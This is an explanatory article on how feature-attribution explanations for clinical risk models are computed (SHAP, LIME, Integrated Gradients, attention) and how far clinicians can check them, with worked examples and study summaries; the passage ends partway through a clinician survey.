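# Explaining Risk Predictions to Clinicians: How Much an Explanation Shows and What Its Reader Must Know

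## Clinical risk models and the explanations shown with them

A clinical risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that outputs the probability of a clinical event or diagnosis for one patient. Hospitals use these models to predict outcomes such as cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), delirium and transfer to intensive care. Developers often add an explanation to the prediction, usually a feature list, which is a short ranking of the risk factors or phrases from the patient's notes that are said to account for it. A clinician with no training in machine learning can check this list against their medical knowledge. Researchers in medical AI have not settled how much that check can show, or what a clinician would need to know to check more.

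### What goes in and what the clinician sees

The inputs to these models, called features, come from the electronic health record. They include vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values, diagnoses, procedures, age, nursing assessments and the text of clinical notes. Clinicians record these data to care for patients, not to supply a model. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) points out that the presence of a test result therefore carries information, because doctors order a test when they suspect something. For example, they commonly measure troponin-T, a marker of damage to the heart muscle, only when they think a heart attack is probable. Some models therefore include whether a test was done as a separate feature, alongside its value.

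The Epic Deterioration Index, from the record-system vendor Epic Systems, is a typical example of how a risk score computed from patient records reaches clinicians. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes its use at Stanford Hospital, where the index turns 31 clinical measures into a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that the patient will need a rapid response team, go to intensive care, suffer a cardiopulmonary arrest or die. At a score of 65, the patient's nurse and physician both receive an alert, with instructions for a joint huddle and a checklist. The hospital chose 65 because a validation study had found that precision (the share of alerts that prove right) and recall (the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert) were both 20 percent at that threshold.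 At that precision, about four in five alerts concern a patient who does not go on to deteriorate, so someone has to judge whether each alert is right.

Many clinicians see a color-coded risk level instead of a number. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a planned trial in which nurses and physicians see a red, yellow, green or grey icon in a column of their patient list. The hospital system in *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* marks the 5 percent of patients at highest risk of delirium in red and the next 10 percent in yellow. Clicking its icon opens a page with the diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and nursing data that went into the model, a random forest (a method that combines the outputs of many decision trees).

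Even a single number can need explaining. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes a display that gave emergency clinicians a COVID-19 risk level from 1 to 10 on the screen they used to decide where a patient should go next. Levels 1 to 6 reflected the estimated risk of needing inpatient care within 72 hours, levels 8 to 10 reflected the estimated risk of needing critical care within 24 hours, and level 7 could reflect either. A clinician who read the ten levels as one continuous scale would have misread them. The same screen linked to pages on how the developers had derived the levels and validated the model.

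A feature list adds information about the individual patient. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* gives two cases. For one patient, the most important features were respiratory rate and oxygen saturation; for the other, they were blood pressure and temperature. The researchers concluded that the first patient was heading towards respiratory failure and the second towards something like sepsis. They used medical knowledge to infer this from the lists, since the alert itself predicted only deterioration. Clinicians find such lists attractive because they contain terms clinicians already use.

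### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over all patients. The two lists just described are local. A statement that age is the model's most important feature across a hospital's population would be global, and it could be true even if age hardly affected the prediction for the patient in bed 12.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are interpretable by design, because a person can follow the calculation. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes one, the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, which converts one set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. The score rises if one sign is badly out of range or if several are out by smaller amounts, and anyone with the scoring chart can redo the sum. A post-hoc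 explanation, by contrast, comes from applying a separate method to a model that has already been trained. Most feature lists for complex models are post-hoc explanations. The method gives each feature an attribution score, a number for its share in the prediction, and the display shows the features with the largest scores.

The two distinctions are independent. The Queensland chart is a global explanation, and the points that one patient collects on it are a local one. Post-hoc methods can be global too. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) started with a neural network of over six million parameters that predicts the probability of each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes from a hospital discharge summary. They then trained a simple linear model for each code to reproduce the network's outputs from the words in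 the summary, so that a reader could look up which words raise or lower a code's predicted probability in any summary.

The Epic index is an ordinal logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Researchers usually count this family of models as interpretable by design, but that helps readers only if the weights are available. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that, as of 2021, Epic had not publicly shared the details of the index's structure, parameters or training.

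An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. It is plausible if it makes sense to a domain expert, whether or not it is faithful. People easily confuse the two because an explanation that makes sense feels correct.

Ghassemi and colleagues discuss a case in which doctors treated pneumonia patients who also had asthma more aggressively, and fewer of them died. A model trained on the records of such patients, with no variable for the level of care, will learn that asthma protects against death from pneumonia. A feature list with the entry "asthma: lowers risk" would describe this model exactly, but a physician would find it absurd.

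Wood-Doughty and colleagues illustrate the reverse with a method that writes concise natural-language summaries unrelated to the calculations behind the prediction. Suppose a sepsis model's score depends mainly on the number of blood tests ordered overnight, but the explanation shown beside it is a raised lactate and a falling blood pressure. Both findings may be in the chart and both are good reasons to worry about sepsis, so the physician would accept the explanation but learn nothing about the model from it.

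Faithfulness comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes measure it. Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared the outputs of their linear models with those of the original network on discharge summaries held back from training. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.79, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was 0.50; 1 would be perfect agreement. The simple models tracked the network but could still differ from it in many cases. Agreement in outputs is also a fairly weak test of faithfulness, because two models can produce the same number in different ways. Only human judgement can settle whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to an expert.

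### How much an explanation rules out

An explanation can be faithful and plausible but reveal very little about the model. Its informativeness is the range of possible model behaviours it rules out. Before reading the explanation, a clinician may know only that the patient scored 70, and a vast number of different models would have given that score. A faithful explanation rules out the models for which it would be false, and the fewer that remain, the more informative it is. An unfaithful explanation also rules out models, but the true one may be among them. Nobody can count the possible models in practice, so two explanations can be clearly compared only when one contains the other. For example, a list that includes the direction of each effect is more informative than the same list without it.

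Very different models could produce the same explanation for a patient, such as a list headed by respiratory rate and oxygen saturation. In one model, risk rises with respiratory rate whatever the oxygen saturation. In another, fast breathing raises risk only when oxygen saturation is low. A third might respond largely to how often nurses took the two measurements, if the display puts value and frequency under the same label. If the next patient breathes fast but has normal oxygen saturation, the first model would raise an alarm and the second would not.

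A model with 31 inputs has 4,495 possible sets of three, and a faithful list of the top three narrows these to one. A short list therefore shows which features counted most for this patient, but it gives almost no information about how they counted, what the other 28 contributed, or what would have changed the result.

A reader may draw on two kinds of knowledge to use an explanation. Medical knowledge includes what a raised lactate means, which conditions tend to occur together, and how this patient looked an hour ago. Machine-learning knowledge includes what an attribution score measures, how a model can rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and why weight may be split between two correlated features or shift from one to the other. Clinicians have deep medical knowledge. As for machine learning, Ghassemi and colleagues noted in 2018 that medical training has traditionally put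 little emphasis on quantitative skills, and that most physicians lacked a robust understanding even of positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct.

Physicians' exposure to AI has grown faster than their training in it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted that January and February, 72 percent of physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81 percent also includes the 9 percent who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Most of the use was for paperwork and literature summaries, but 17 percent of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis. 27 percent had received no training in AI from any source, and 11 percent of those who had received some described it as "a lot".

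A clinician can use medical knowledge to judge a short list in clinical words, but such a list leaves much open about how the model works. A fuller explanation rules out more possibilities, but it is written in terms of the model's weights, interactions between features, and the comparison case against which a method measures its scores. Wood-Doughty and colleagues describe this as a tension between description and brevity, and think explanations typically cannot be perfect at both. Their example is a method that describes a model accurately in high-dimensional feature vectors, which no human can interpret.

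Current methods tend to have this trade-off, but it is not inevitable, because the definition of informativeness does not depend on vocabulary. The sentence "this model never uses the nurses' notes" is in plain clinical English, and it rules out a very wide range of behaviour. The Queensland chart is even more informative, since it gives the complete model in terms of breathing, blood pressure and alertness. This is possible because the model is small. When a model has millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to anything a clinician has a word for, an explanation must either leave most of the model out or describe it in terms the reader does not know.

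### What ten clinicians in Toronto asked for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto about what they would like from the explanations shown with risk models. Six worked in the intensive care unit and four in the emergency department. Half had finished their residency and half were still residents. Each interview lasted 45 minutes to an hour and centered on a hypothetical scenario.

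The intensive-care clinicians imagined a model that follows a patient's vital signs and updates the probability of cardiac arrest within the next few minutes. An alarm warns them that a patient is at imminent risk, which they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a system that ranks incoming patients by urgency from the first triage. It places a patient who looks generally well in the high-risk category. In both scenarios, the model's prediction conflicts with the clinician's own impression, which is when clinicians most need an explanation.

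The clinicians wanted first to know which variables had driven the prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They wanted this largely for justification, because they would have to defend a decision to patients and colleagues, and a number alone gave them little to say. They wanted to see how important each variable was for the individual patient (a local explanation) and for the population (a global one). In these time-pressed settings, they had little use for a display of similar past patients. One senior intensive-care clinician wanted "to know the equation to know what the weights are", but then acknowledged that this might be too much detail to help.

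The clinicians also wanted to know what information a model lacked, such as a particular piece of history or some aspect of the patient. They did not expect perfect predictions, and they would accept a less accurate model as long as it was clear why it fell short. A list of the variables driving a prediction cannot meet this need, because it includes only what the model used.

The study interviewed only ten people at one children's hospital, and the researchers call it an exploratory pilot. The interviewers asked directly whether the top measurements behind a prediction would be useful, so the enthusiasm for feature lists was partly prompted. The clinicians also described what they would want from an imagined system, which may differ from what would help them with a real one. The researchers had approached people already familiar with machine-learning tools in medicine, some of whom had taken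 part in research on them. If anything, this familiarity should have made participants more likely to ask for technical detail, so their general preference for a few clinically meaningful variables is a little more informative.

Developers have since tried to meet the second wish in part. The sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of giving a prediction, for instance when data are missing or erroneous. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the model's later use in two San Diego emergency departments, where it reached nurses through an advisory. Staff can tell from the label that the model has no sound basis for a score, but they have to find out for themselves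 which piece of the patient's history was missing.

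## How the lists are computed and what they leave out

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared six ways of computing attribution scores on hospital records. They point out that all six produce output in the same format and differ mainly in the theory behind the scores and how they are calculated. Two lists can therefore look alike even though their numbers mean different things.

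### Coefficient times value

The lists are easiest to compute for a linear model such as logistic regression. Each feature adds its value multiplied by a coefficient to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the patient's risk. The list can show these contributions directly.

Suppose the coefficient for age is 0.03 per year. Age then contributes 2.1 for a 70-year-old and would rank near the top of the list for almost every older patient. That is little help to a clinician who wants to know why this patient's risk is higher than other patients'. Developers can subtract a typical value first. If the average age is 65, age contributes only 0.03 × (70 − 65) = 0.15. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive this version, coefficient × (value − mean), as a special case of a more general method. The comparison case, here someone with average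 values, is the reference patient, which researchers often call the baseline.

These scores describe a linear model's arithmetic exactly. In deriving them, Lundberg and Lee also assume that the features vary independently, which is rarely true of vital signs.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Many risk models are not linear, and then it is less obvious how to divide up a prediction. Take an invented model, Model A, with two yes-or-no features:

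log-odds = −3 + 1.2 (high lactate) + 0.8 (fast breathing) + 0.9 (both present)

The last term is an interaction, an amount the model adds only when both findings occur together. A patient with neither finding has log-odds of −3, a risk of about 5 percent, while a patient with both has log-odds of −0.1, a risk of 47.5 percent. A feature list has to divide the difference of 2.9 between the two findings, although 0.9 of it comes from the interaction and belongs to neither finding alone.

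Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging each finding's contribution over every order in which the findings could be added. High lactate adds 1.2 if it comes first and 2.1 if it comes after fast breathing, because the second figure includes the interaction between them. Its score is the average, 1.65. Fast breathing adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1.7 if it comes second, so its score is 1.25. The two scores sum to 2.9.

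For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S runs through every set of features that does not include i, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S.

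Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, applies this formula to predictions. It starts from the average prediction, which is what one would expect knowing nothing about the patient, and defines f(S) as the expected prediction given the features in S. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing a prediction into a sum has three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are sensible rules for dividing a total, but the proof does not show that a reader can learn much about the model from the resulting list.

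The calculation also needs shortcuts. A model with 31 features has more than two billion possible sets of features, so software uses only a sample. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients, often treating the features as independent. The model may then make a prediction for a patient with one person's blood pressure and another's heart rate, a combination no real patient would have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suspected in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that combinations unlike anything in the training data could distort the scores.

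### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction without access to the model's internals. To explain a prediction from a clinical note, LIME makes many copies of the note with random words deleted and records the model's prediction for each copy. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then selects a fixed number of words and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which of those words are present. This linear model's coefficients are the scores. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour and "no fatigue" counts against.

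LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear for notes similar to the one being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind when that assumption fails, and they suggest measuring how well the small model fits and telling the user. Deleting words also has to leave sensible text, but it can reverse the meaning. If LIME deletes "no" from "no fever", the copy describes a patient with a fever.

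LIME's scores depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance from the real patient. If the real patient has a weight of 1, each version with one finding deleted has 1/2, and the version with both deleted has 1/4, the linear model that best fits Model A's log-odds gives high lactate 1.8 and fast breathing 1.4. It puts the patient's log-odds at −0.2, while Model A puts them at −0.1. With equal weights, the scores would be 1.65 and 1.25, the same as the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME's weights as a rule of thumb under which the scores may not add up to the prediction. They worked out the weights that make the linear fit always recover the Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, became a standard way to estimate those values.

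### Integrated Gradients

One way to score features is by the gradient of the model's output, which measures how much the output changes when each feature changes slightly. These scores can mislead where the output levels off. Suppose a model stops raising the risk once lactate passes 4 mmol/L. For a patient at 6, a small change in lactate has no effect, so its gradient is zero even if lactate is the reason for the alarm.

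Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by starting from the reference patient and moving in a straight line to the real one, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the patient, x′ is the reference patient, F is the model, and α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. Software approximates the integral by running the model 20 to 300 times. The scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the two patients. In Model A, the sensitivity to lactate rises steadily from 1.2 to 2.1 along the line, so lactate's score is 1.65, again the same as its Shapley value.

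Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two features. Both features are 0 in the reference, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to explain. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with the value 1, because it alone limits the output, while Shapley values give each feature half. The researchers concede that the choice between these answers is "somewhat subjective". Mathematical proofs do not settle it, because each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offer new sets of requirements.

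Integrated Gradients works only with models whose output changes smoothly enough to have useful gradients, which rules out random forests because their output changes in jumps. Some points on the line from reference to patient describe people who could not exist, such as someone with half a diagnosis of diabetes.

### Attention weights

Attention weights come from inside the model. In a neural network with a simple attention layer, each word of a note becomes a vector, and the network bases its prediction on a weighted average of these vectors. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so a developer can shade each word according to its weight. The weights don't show direction, so a heavily shaded word may have raised the risk or lowered it. Using them as an explanation also assumes that the vector at a word's position represents only that word, but in many networks it also contains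 information from the surrounding words.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, used a model to predict death in hospital from intensive-care admission notes and shaded the 30 percent of words with the highest attention weights. The shaded words included "cardiac" and "received CPR", but also "of" and "with", which several of the surveyed clinicians found distracting. LIME, applied to the same model, highlighted words such as "intubated" and "unresponsive".

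Researchers had been arguing about such shading since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks on a range of language tasks, including detecting a diabetes code and telling chronic from acute anemia in hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its ranking of the words should match other measures of importance. On the two medical tasks, its average rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words, the correlation was 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia.

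Jain and Wallace also looked for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" gave practically the same output. An important exception was patients with diabetes, for whom changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace thought this was because a few words in these patients' summaries were strong indicators of the disease.

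Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had found them separately for each text, by shuffling the original weights or running an automatic search, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while giving weight to different words. They succeeded, although they could not move the weights as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace had.

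They then tested whether the weights contained useful information by passing them to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the imitators' weights and 0.40 when every word counted equally. On the anemia task, however, the network scored just as well with the imitators' weights as with the originals.

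The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention is often far from arbitrary, but they also confirmed that networks with the same predictions can give high attention weights to different words. They concluded that this is a concern for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, but that shading words by attention may still provide a plausible one.

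Later work has mostly moved away from raw attention weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts Serrano and Smith's 2019 finding that combining each weight with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weight alone. Fan and colleagues found something similar for hospital data. They removed the features that each method ranked as relevant and, separately, those it ranked as irrelevant. If a ranking is faithful, the predicted probability should fall sharply when the relevant features are removed and hardly at all when the irrelevant ones are. Attention combined with gradients did better than Integrated Gradients in four of six comparisons and ran about 15 times faster.

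Even so, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as contested and notes that most earlier studies used text classifiers rather than models that generate text. Some developers now test their own models. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a network for irregular time series, reports that masking the three variables with the least attention hardly changed the prediction error. This result supports the low end of that network's ranking, but it is not evidence about other networks' weights.

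### One list, two models

As with respiratory rate and oxygen saturation earlier, different models can share a list even when the method works exactly as intended. Let Model B be a purely additive model with the same starting point as Model A:

log-odds = −3 + 1.65 (high lactate) + 1.25 (fast breathing)

A patient with both findings again has log-odds of −0.1 and a risk of 47.5 percent. The Shapley values are again 1.65 and 1.25, and Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers. The clinician sees the same risk and list, but the models give different risks for other patients.

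| Findings | Risk under Model A | Risk under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Fast breathing only | 10% | 15% |
| High lactate only | 14% | 21% |
| Both | 47.5% | 47.5% |

If the hospital set its alarm at 20 percent, a patient with high lactate alone would trigger it under Model B but not under Model A. If the first patient's breathing settles and the lactate stays high, Model A's estimate falls to 14 percent and Model B's to 21, so only Model B's estimate stays above the alarm threshold.

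The two models' Shapley values match exactly only on the log-odds scale. In percentage points of risk, they are about 23 and 19 for Model A and 24 and 18 for Model B. LIME, with the weights used above, would also give different numbers for the two models. But lactate comes first in all of these lists, and a reader who sees only one has nothing to compare it with.

### What else drops out

A score also doesn't show the shape of a feature's effect. A patient's low potassium might get a score of +0.6 from a model in which risk rises steadily as potassium falls. It could get the same score from a model in which risk rises when potassium is either too low or too high, as a physician would expect. Only the second model would raise its estimate for a patient whose potassium is dangerously high.

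The choice of reference patient can change the scores in a list and which findings appear in it. If the patient in Model A is compared with someone who is already breathing fast, instead of with someone who has neither finding, high lactate gets the whole difference of 2.1, and fast breathing gets zero and disappears from the list. Both lists are correct, but the first explains why this patient is at higher risk than a patient with neither finding, and the second explains why the risk is higher than for others who breathe fast. For Model B, the second comparison would give lactate 1.65. A second reference can therefore show a difference between models that did not appear with the first, provided that the reader knows what the references are. The reference also determines whether a normal or absent finding can get a score.

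In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used Integrated Gradients to explain a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Their reference was the median of 100 randomly chosen cases from the training data. The model had 55 features, measured at various times. Each display showed the five features with the largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the study's counterfactual or rule-based explanations, for a total of five to seven.

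The features left out by a cut-off like this can together contribute more than those listed. If the top five features each score 0.4 and the other fifty each score 0.05, the listed features contribute 2.0 in total and the omitted ones 2.5. Brown and colleagues also rescaled the scores, so that a value of 4.5 for a patient's oxygen supply meant 4.5 standard deviations above the average score. This makes the largest contributions easy to spot, but readers can no longer add up the scores or convert them into risk.

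Finally, attribution scores don't show why a feature predicts the outcome. A high score for lactate may reflect poor circulation in the patients the model learned from or, as with troponin, what their doctors suspected when they ordered the test. Markus, Kors and colleagues warn in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* that readers can mistake such explanations for statements about cause. A drug that lowers lactate would lower the score on the screen whether or not it helped the patient.

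### Lists that change

Markus and colleagues, drawing on several of their own studies of real health records, report that different methods of measuring feature importance produce different explanations. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, but some is error. Fan and colleagues compared explanation methods on three prediction tasks, each with three neural networks. LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster method related to Integrated Gradients, each did worse than a random ranking of features in three of the nine cases. SHAP did better than the random ranking in all nine but worse than Integrated Gradients in seven.

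This evidence is useful because it comes from hospital data, but the test has a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out. Removing features creates unnatural cases, and a prediction may change simply because the model wasn't trained on anything like them. The results also come from neural networks for time series, and may not hold for the simpler models that many hospitals use.

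Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME for such networks partly because explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. That is a serious obstacle to auditing a model across a whole population. For one patient, SHAP would take about eight seconds and LIME about two, which a clinician could probably accept.

SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so running the same method again on the same model and patient may give different scores and a different list. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports substantial changes among the top features across repeated runs, including which feature came first, even for high-confidence predictions. The paper recommends treating a single run's output as one draw from a distribution. Feature lists on ward screens normally come without a warning that another run could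 give a different list.

Retraining a model can also change the lists. Hospitals retrain models as new data arrive, and training often involves chance. When two features are closely correlated, a model can rely on either with little effect on its accuracy, so small random differences in training determine which one gets more weight. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One of its experiments trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23 percent of feature pairs, and for the least stable pair, the two possible orders were almost equally common.

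Similar instability occurs in models of clinical risk. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, using data from the Framingham heart study. In one member of the ensemble, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors according to SHAP. In others they ranked lower, sometimes last. Markus and colleagues found that even the sign of a coefficient could differ between models, so that the same feature raised the risk in one and lowered it in another. They advise caution about calling the features in a prediction model "risk factors".

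If the list changes after the model is retrained, both versions may be faithful, because the old model may have relied on systolic pressure and the new one on diastolic pressure. If the list changes between two runs on the same model, at most one version can have the correct scores. In both cases the clinician sees a new feature at the top and cannot tell from the list whether the model has changed.

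Developers can reduce the instability by averaging scores across models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, scores on synthetic data became nearly stable after averaging over about 25 models. But the averaged list describes the group of models, so if the hospital uses only one of them to raise alarms, the list may still show the wrong reasons for a particular alarm.

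## How clinicians check a list against what they know

Clinicians usually have some idea of what is wrong with a patient and which findings matter before they read a feature list, based on the examination, the chart and earlier patients. They compare the list with that expectation, and tend to trust the prediction more if the items and the direction of their effects make sense and to doubt it if something looks wrong. In the interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Another senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink, so the comparison can also change a clinician's mind about the patient.

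### Errors the check can catch

The check works well on errors in the patient's data. Suppose a deterioration alert lists a respiratory rate of 88 as its main reason. A nurse can see that the patient is breathing far more slowly than that, and may guess that somebody typed the heart rate into the wrong field. Similarly, if the list includes "pneumonia" and the patient had it four years ago, the physician knows that the prediction rests partly on an outdated diagnosis. Both errors concern the patient, so the clinician can spot them without knowing how the model works. The list does have to show values and dates, because "respiratory rate" on its own would not reveal the error.

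Clinicians can also notice when an explanation shows an effect in the wrong direction. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a Shanghai hospital that recommends insulin doses and shows the ten most important items behind each one. One patient's dose before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In an early version of the explanation, this combination appeared as a reason to lower the next dose. A diabetes specialist would see that as backwards, because the patient's glucose had gone up on less insulin.

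Three endocrinologists judged the items from that early version in 40 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the items named a feature that affects insulin dosage, but only 63 percent also had the right direction, and 53 percent had both the right direction and the right size. A reader who checked only the feature names would have accepted many items that the endocrinologists thought were wrong.

A clinician cannot tell from an odd item alone whether the fault is in the data, the model, the explanation method or their own expectation. He and colleagues treated the insulin example as a fault in the explanation, and constrained the explanation method so that its scores would fit medical knowledge. The share of items that were right in all three respects rose to 74 percent, but the insulin model stayed the same. If the early scores were bad estimates, the constraints may have made the lists more faithful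 to the model. But if the model did treat that combination as a reason for less insulin, the constraints would hide this from the physician, who needs to know it.

Clinicians also have to check the list properly. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviews ten studies, including one in which Naiseh and colleagues (2021) interviewed physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some of them skipped the explanations because they found them redundant, too complex or too slow to read. Others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. A clinician who wants confirmation and stops at the first familiar item will find almost any list sensible.

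### The check as a diagnostic test

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by how often it is positive in people with the disease and in people without it. A clinician's check of a list can be judged the same way, by how often the list looks odd when the prediction rests on faulty grounds and how often it looks odd when the grounds are sound. The faulty grounds might be another patient's laboratory result or a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold in other settings.

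Suppose that 10 percent of predictions rest on faulty grounds, and that the list looks sensible for 90 percent of the sound predictions and 60 percent of the faulty ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 predictions, the clinician would see:

| | Sound grounds | Faulty grounds | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| List looks sensible | 810 | 60 | 7% |
| List looks odd | 90 | 40 | 31% |
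| All predictions | 900 | 100 | 10% |

A sensible list lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 percent to 7, because familiar items turn up in faulty predictions too. A score calculated from the wrong patient's lactate, for example, still has lactate at the top of its list. An odd list raises the chance to 31 percent, which is a good reason to look again, but a clinician who dismissed every prediction with an odd list would reject 90 sound ones to avoid 40 faulty ones. Looking up the odd item in the chart is usually better, since it takes a minute and may show whether the prediction is sound.

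The chance of a fault after seeing the list depends a lot on how likely a fault was beforehand. If only 1 percent of predictions were faulty, an odd list would raise the chance to about 4 percent. If 30 percent were faulty, an odd list would raise the chance to 63 percent, and a sensible list would lower it only to 22 percent. The clinicians interviewed in Toronto particularly wanted explanations when they disagreed with the model. Faults are probably more common in those cases than among unsurprising predictions, so an odd list should cause more concern there, and a sensible one should not be taken to rule out a fault.

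Readers can be stricter or more lenient, much as a hospital can move its alarm threshold. A reader who objects to anything slightly unusual might find 70 percent of the faulty lists odd, but also 30 percent of the sound ones. That reader would catch 70 faults instead of 40, but would also raise 270 false alarms instead of 90.

The check also depends on the explanation method. If the method's lists change from run to run, some sound predictions will come with odd lists. If it produces sensible reasons whatever the model has done, faulty predictions will look sensible as often as sound ones, and clinicians will learn nothing from the check.

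A prediction can also be wrong even when the grounds for it are sound. Most of the Epic index's alerts at Stanford, for example, concern patients who do not go on to deteriorate. Many of these patients may really have had fast breathing and low oxygen, and then recovered. Their lists would be accurate and sensible, so checking them would not reveal which alerts were false.

To measure the real rates, researchers would have to show clinicians the lists for predictions already known to be sound or faulty. In many studies, they have instead asked whether clinicians find the explanations reasonable, which is an easier question.

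### What 32 clinicians found reasonable

Hou and Wang surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States about the explanations for their model, which predicts death in hospital. They recruited the clinicians through Upwork, a website for freelance work. Twenty-five were nurses or nurse practitioners and three were physicians, and most had more than five years of clinical experience. The model classified about 88 percent of test patients correctly. Only about one in ten of these patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right slightly more often, though it would have missed every death.

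Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation, in random order, with a description of how it worked:

- LIME highlighted words in two colours, one for words that counted towards death and one for words that counted towards survival.
- Attention weights highlighted words in a single colour.
- A search for similar patients retrieved the three closest matches from the training data.
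- GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a free-text rationale with three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against.

The participants rated how understandable, reasonable and useful each explanation was, wrote comments, and then ranked the four.

Participants made this check when they commented on the highlighted words. Fourteen said that LIME's words matched their own thinking, and one of them praised "intubated" in particular. Another was pleased that the model gave weight to the patient's age. One participant approved of the medical terms among the attention highlights "because my brain thinks those are important too". But 21 of the 32 complained that these highlights, which also included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. The explanation method may be more to blame for this than the model. Earlier experiments on attention showed that a prediction need not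 depend on a heavily weighted word, so an odd highlight can easily accompany a sound prediction.

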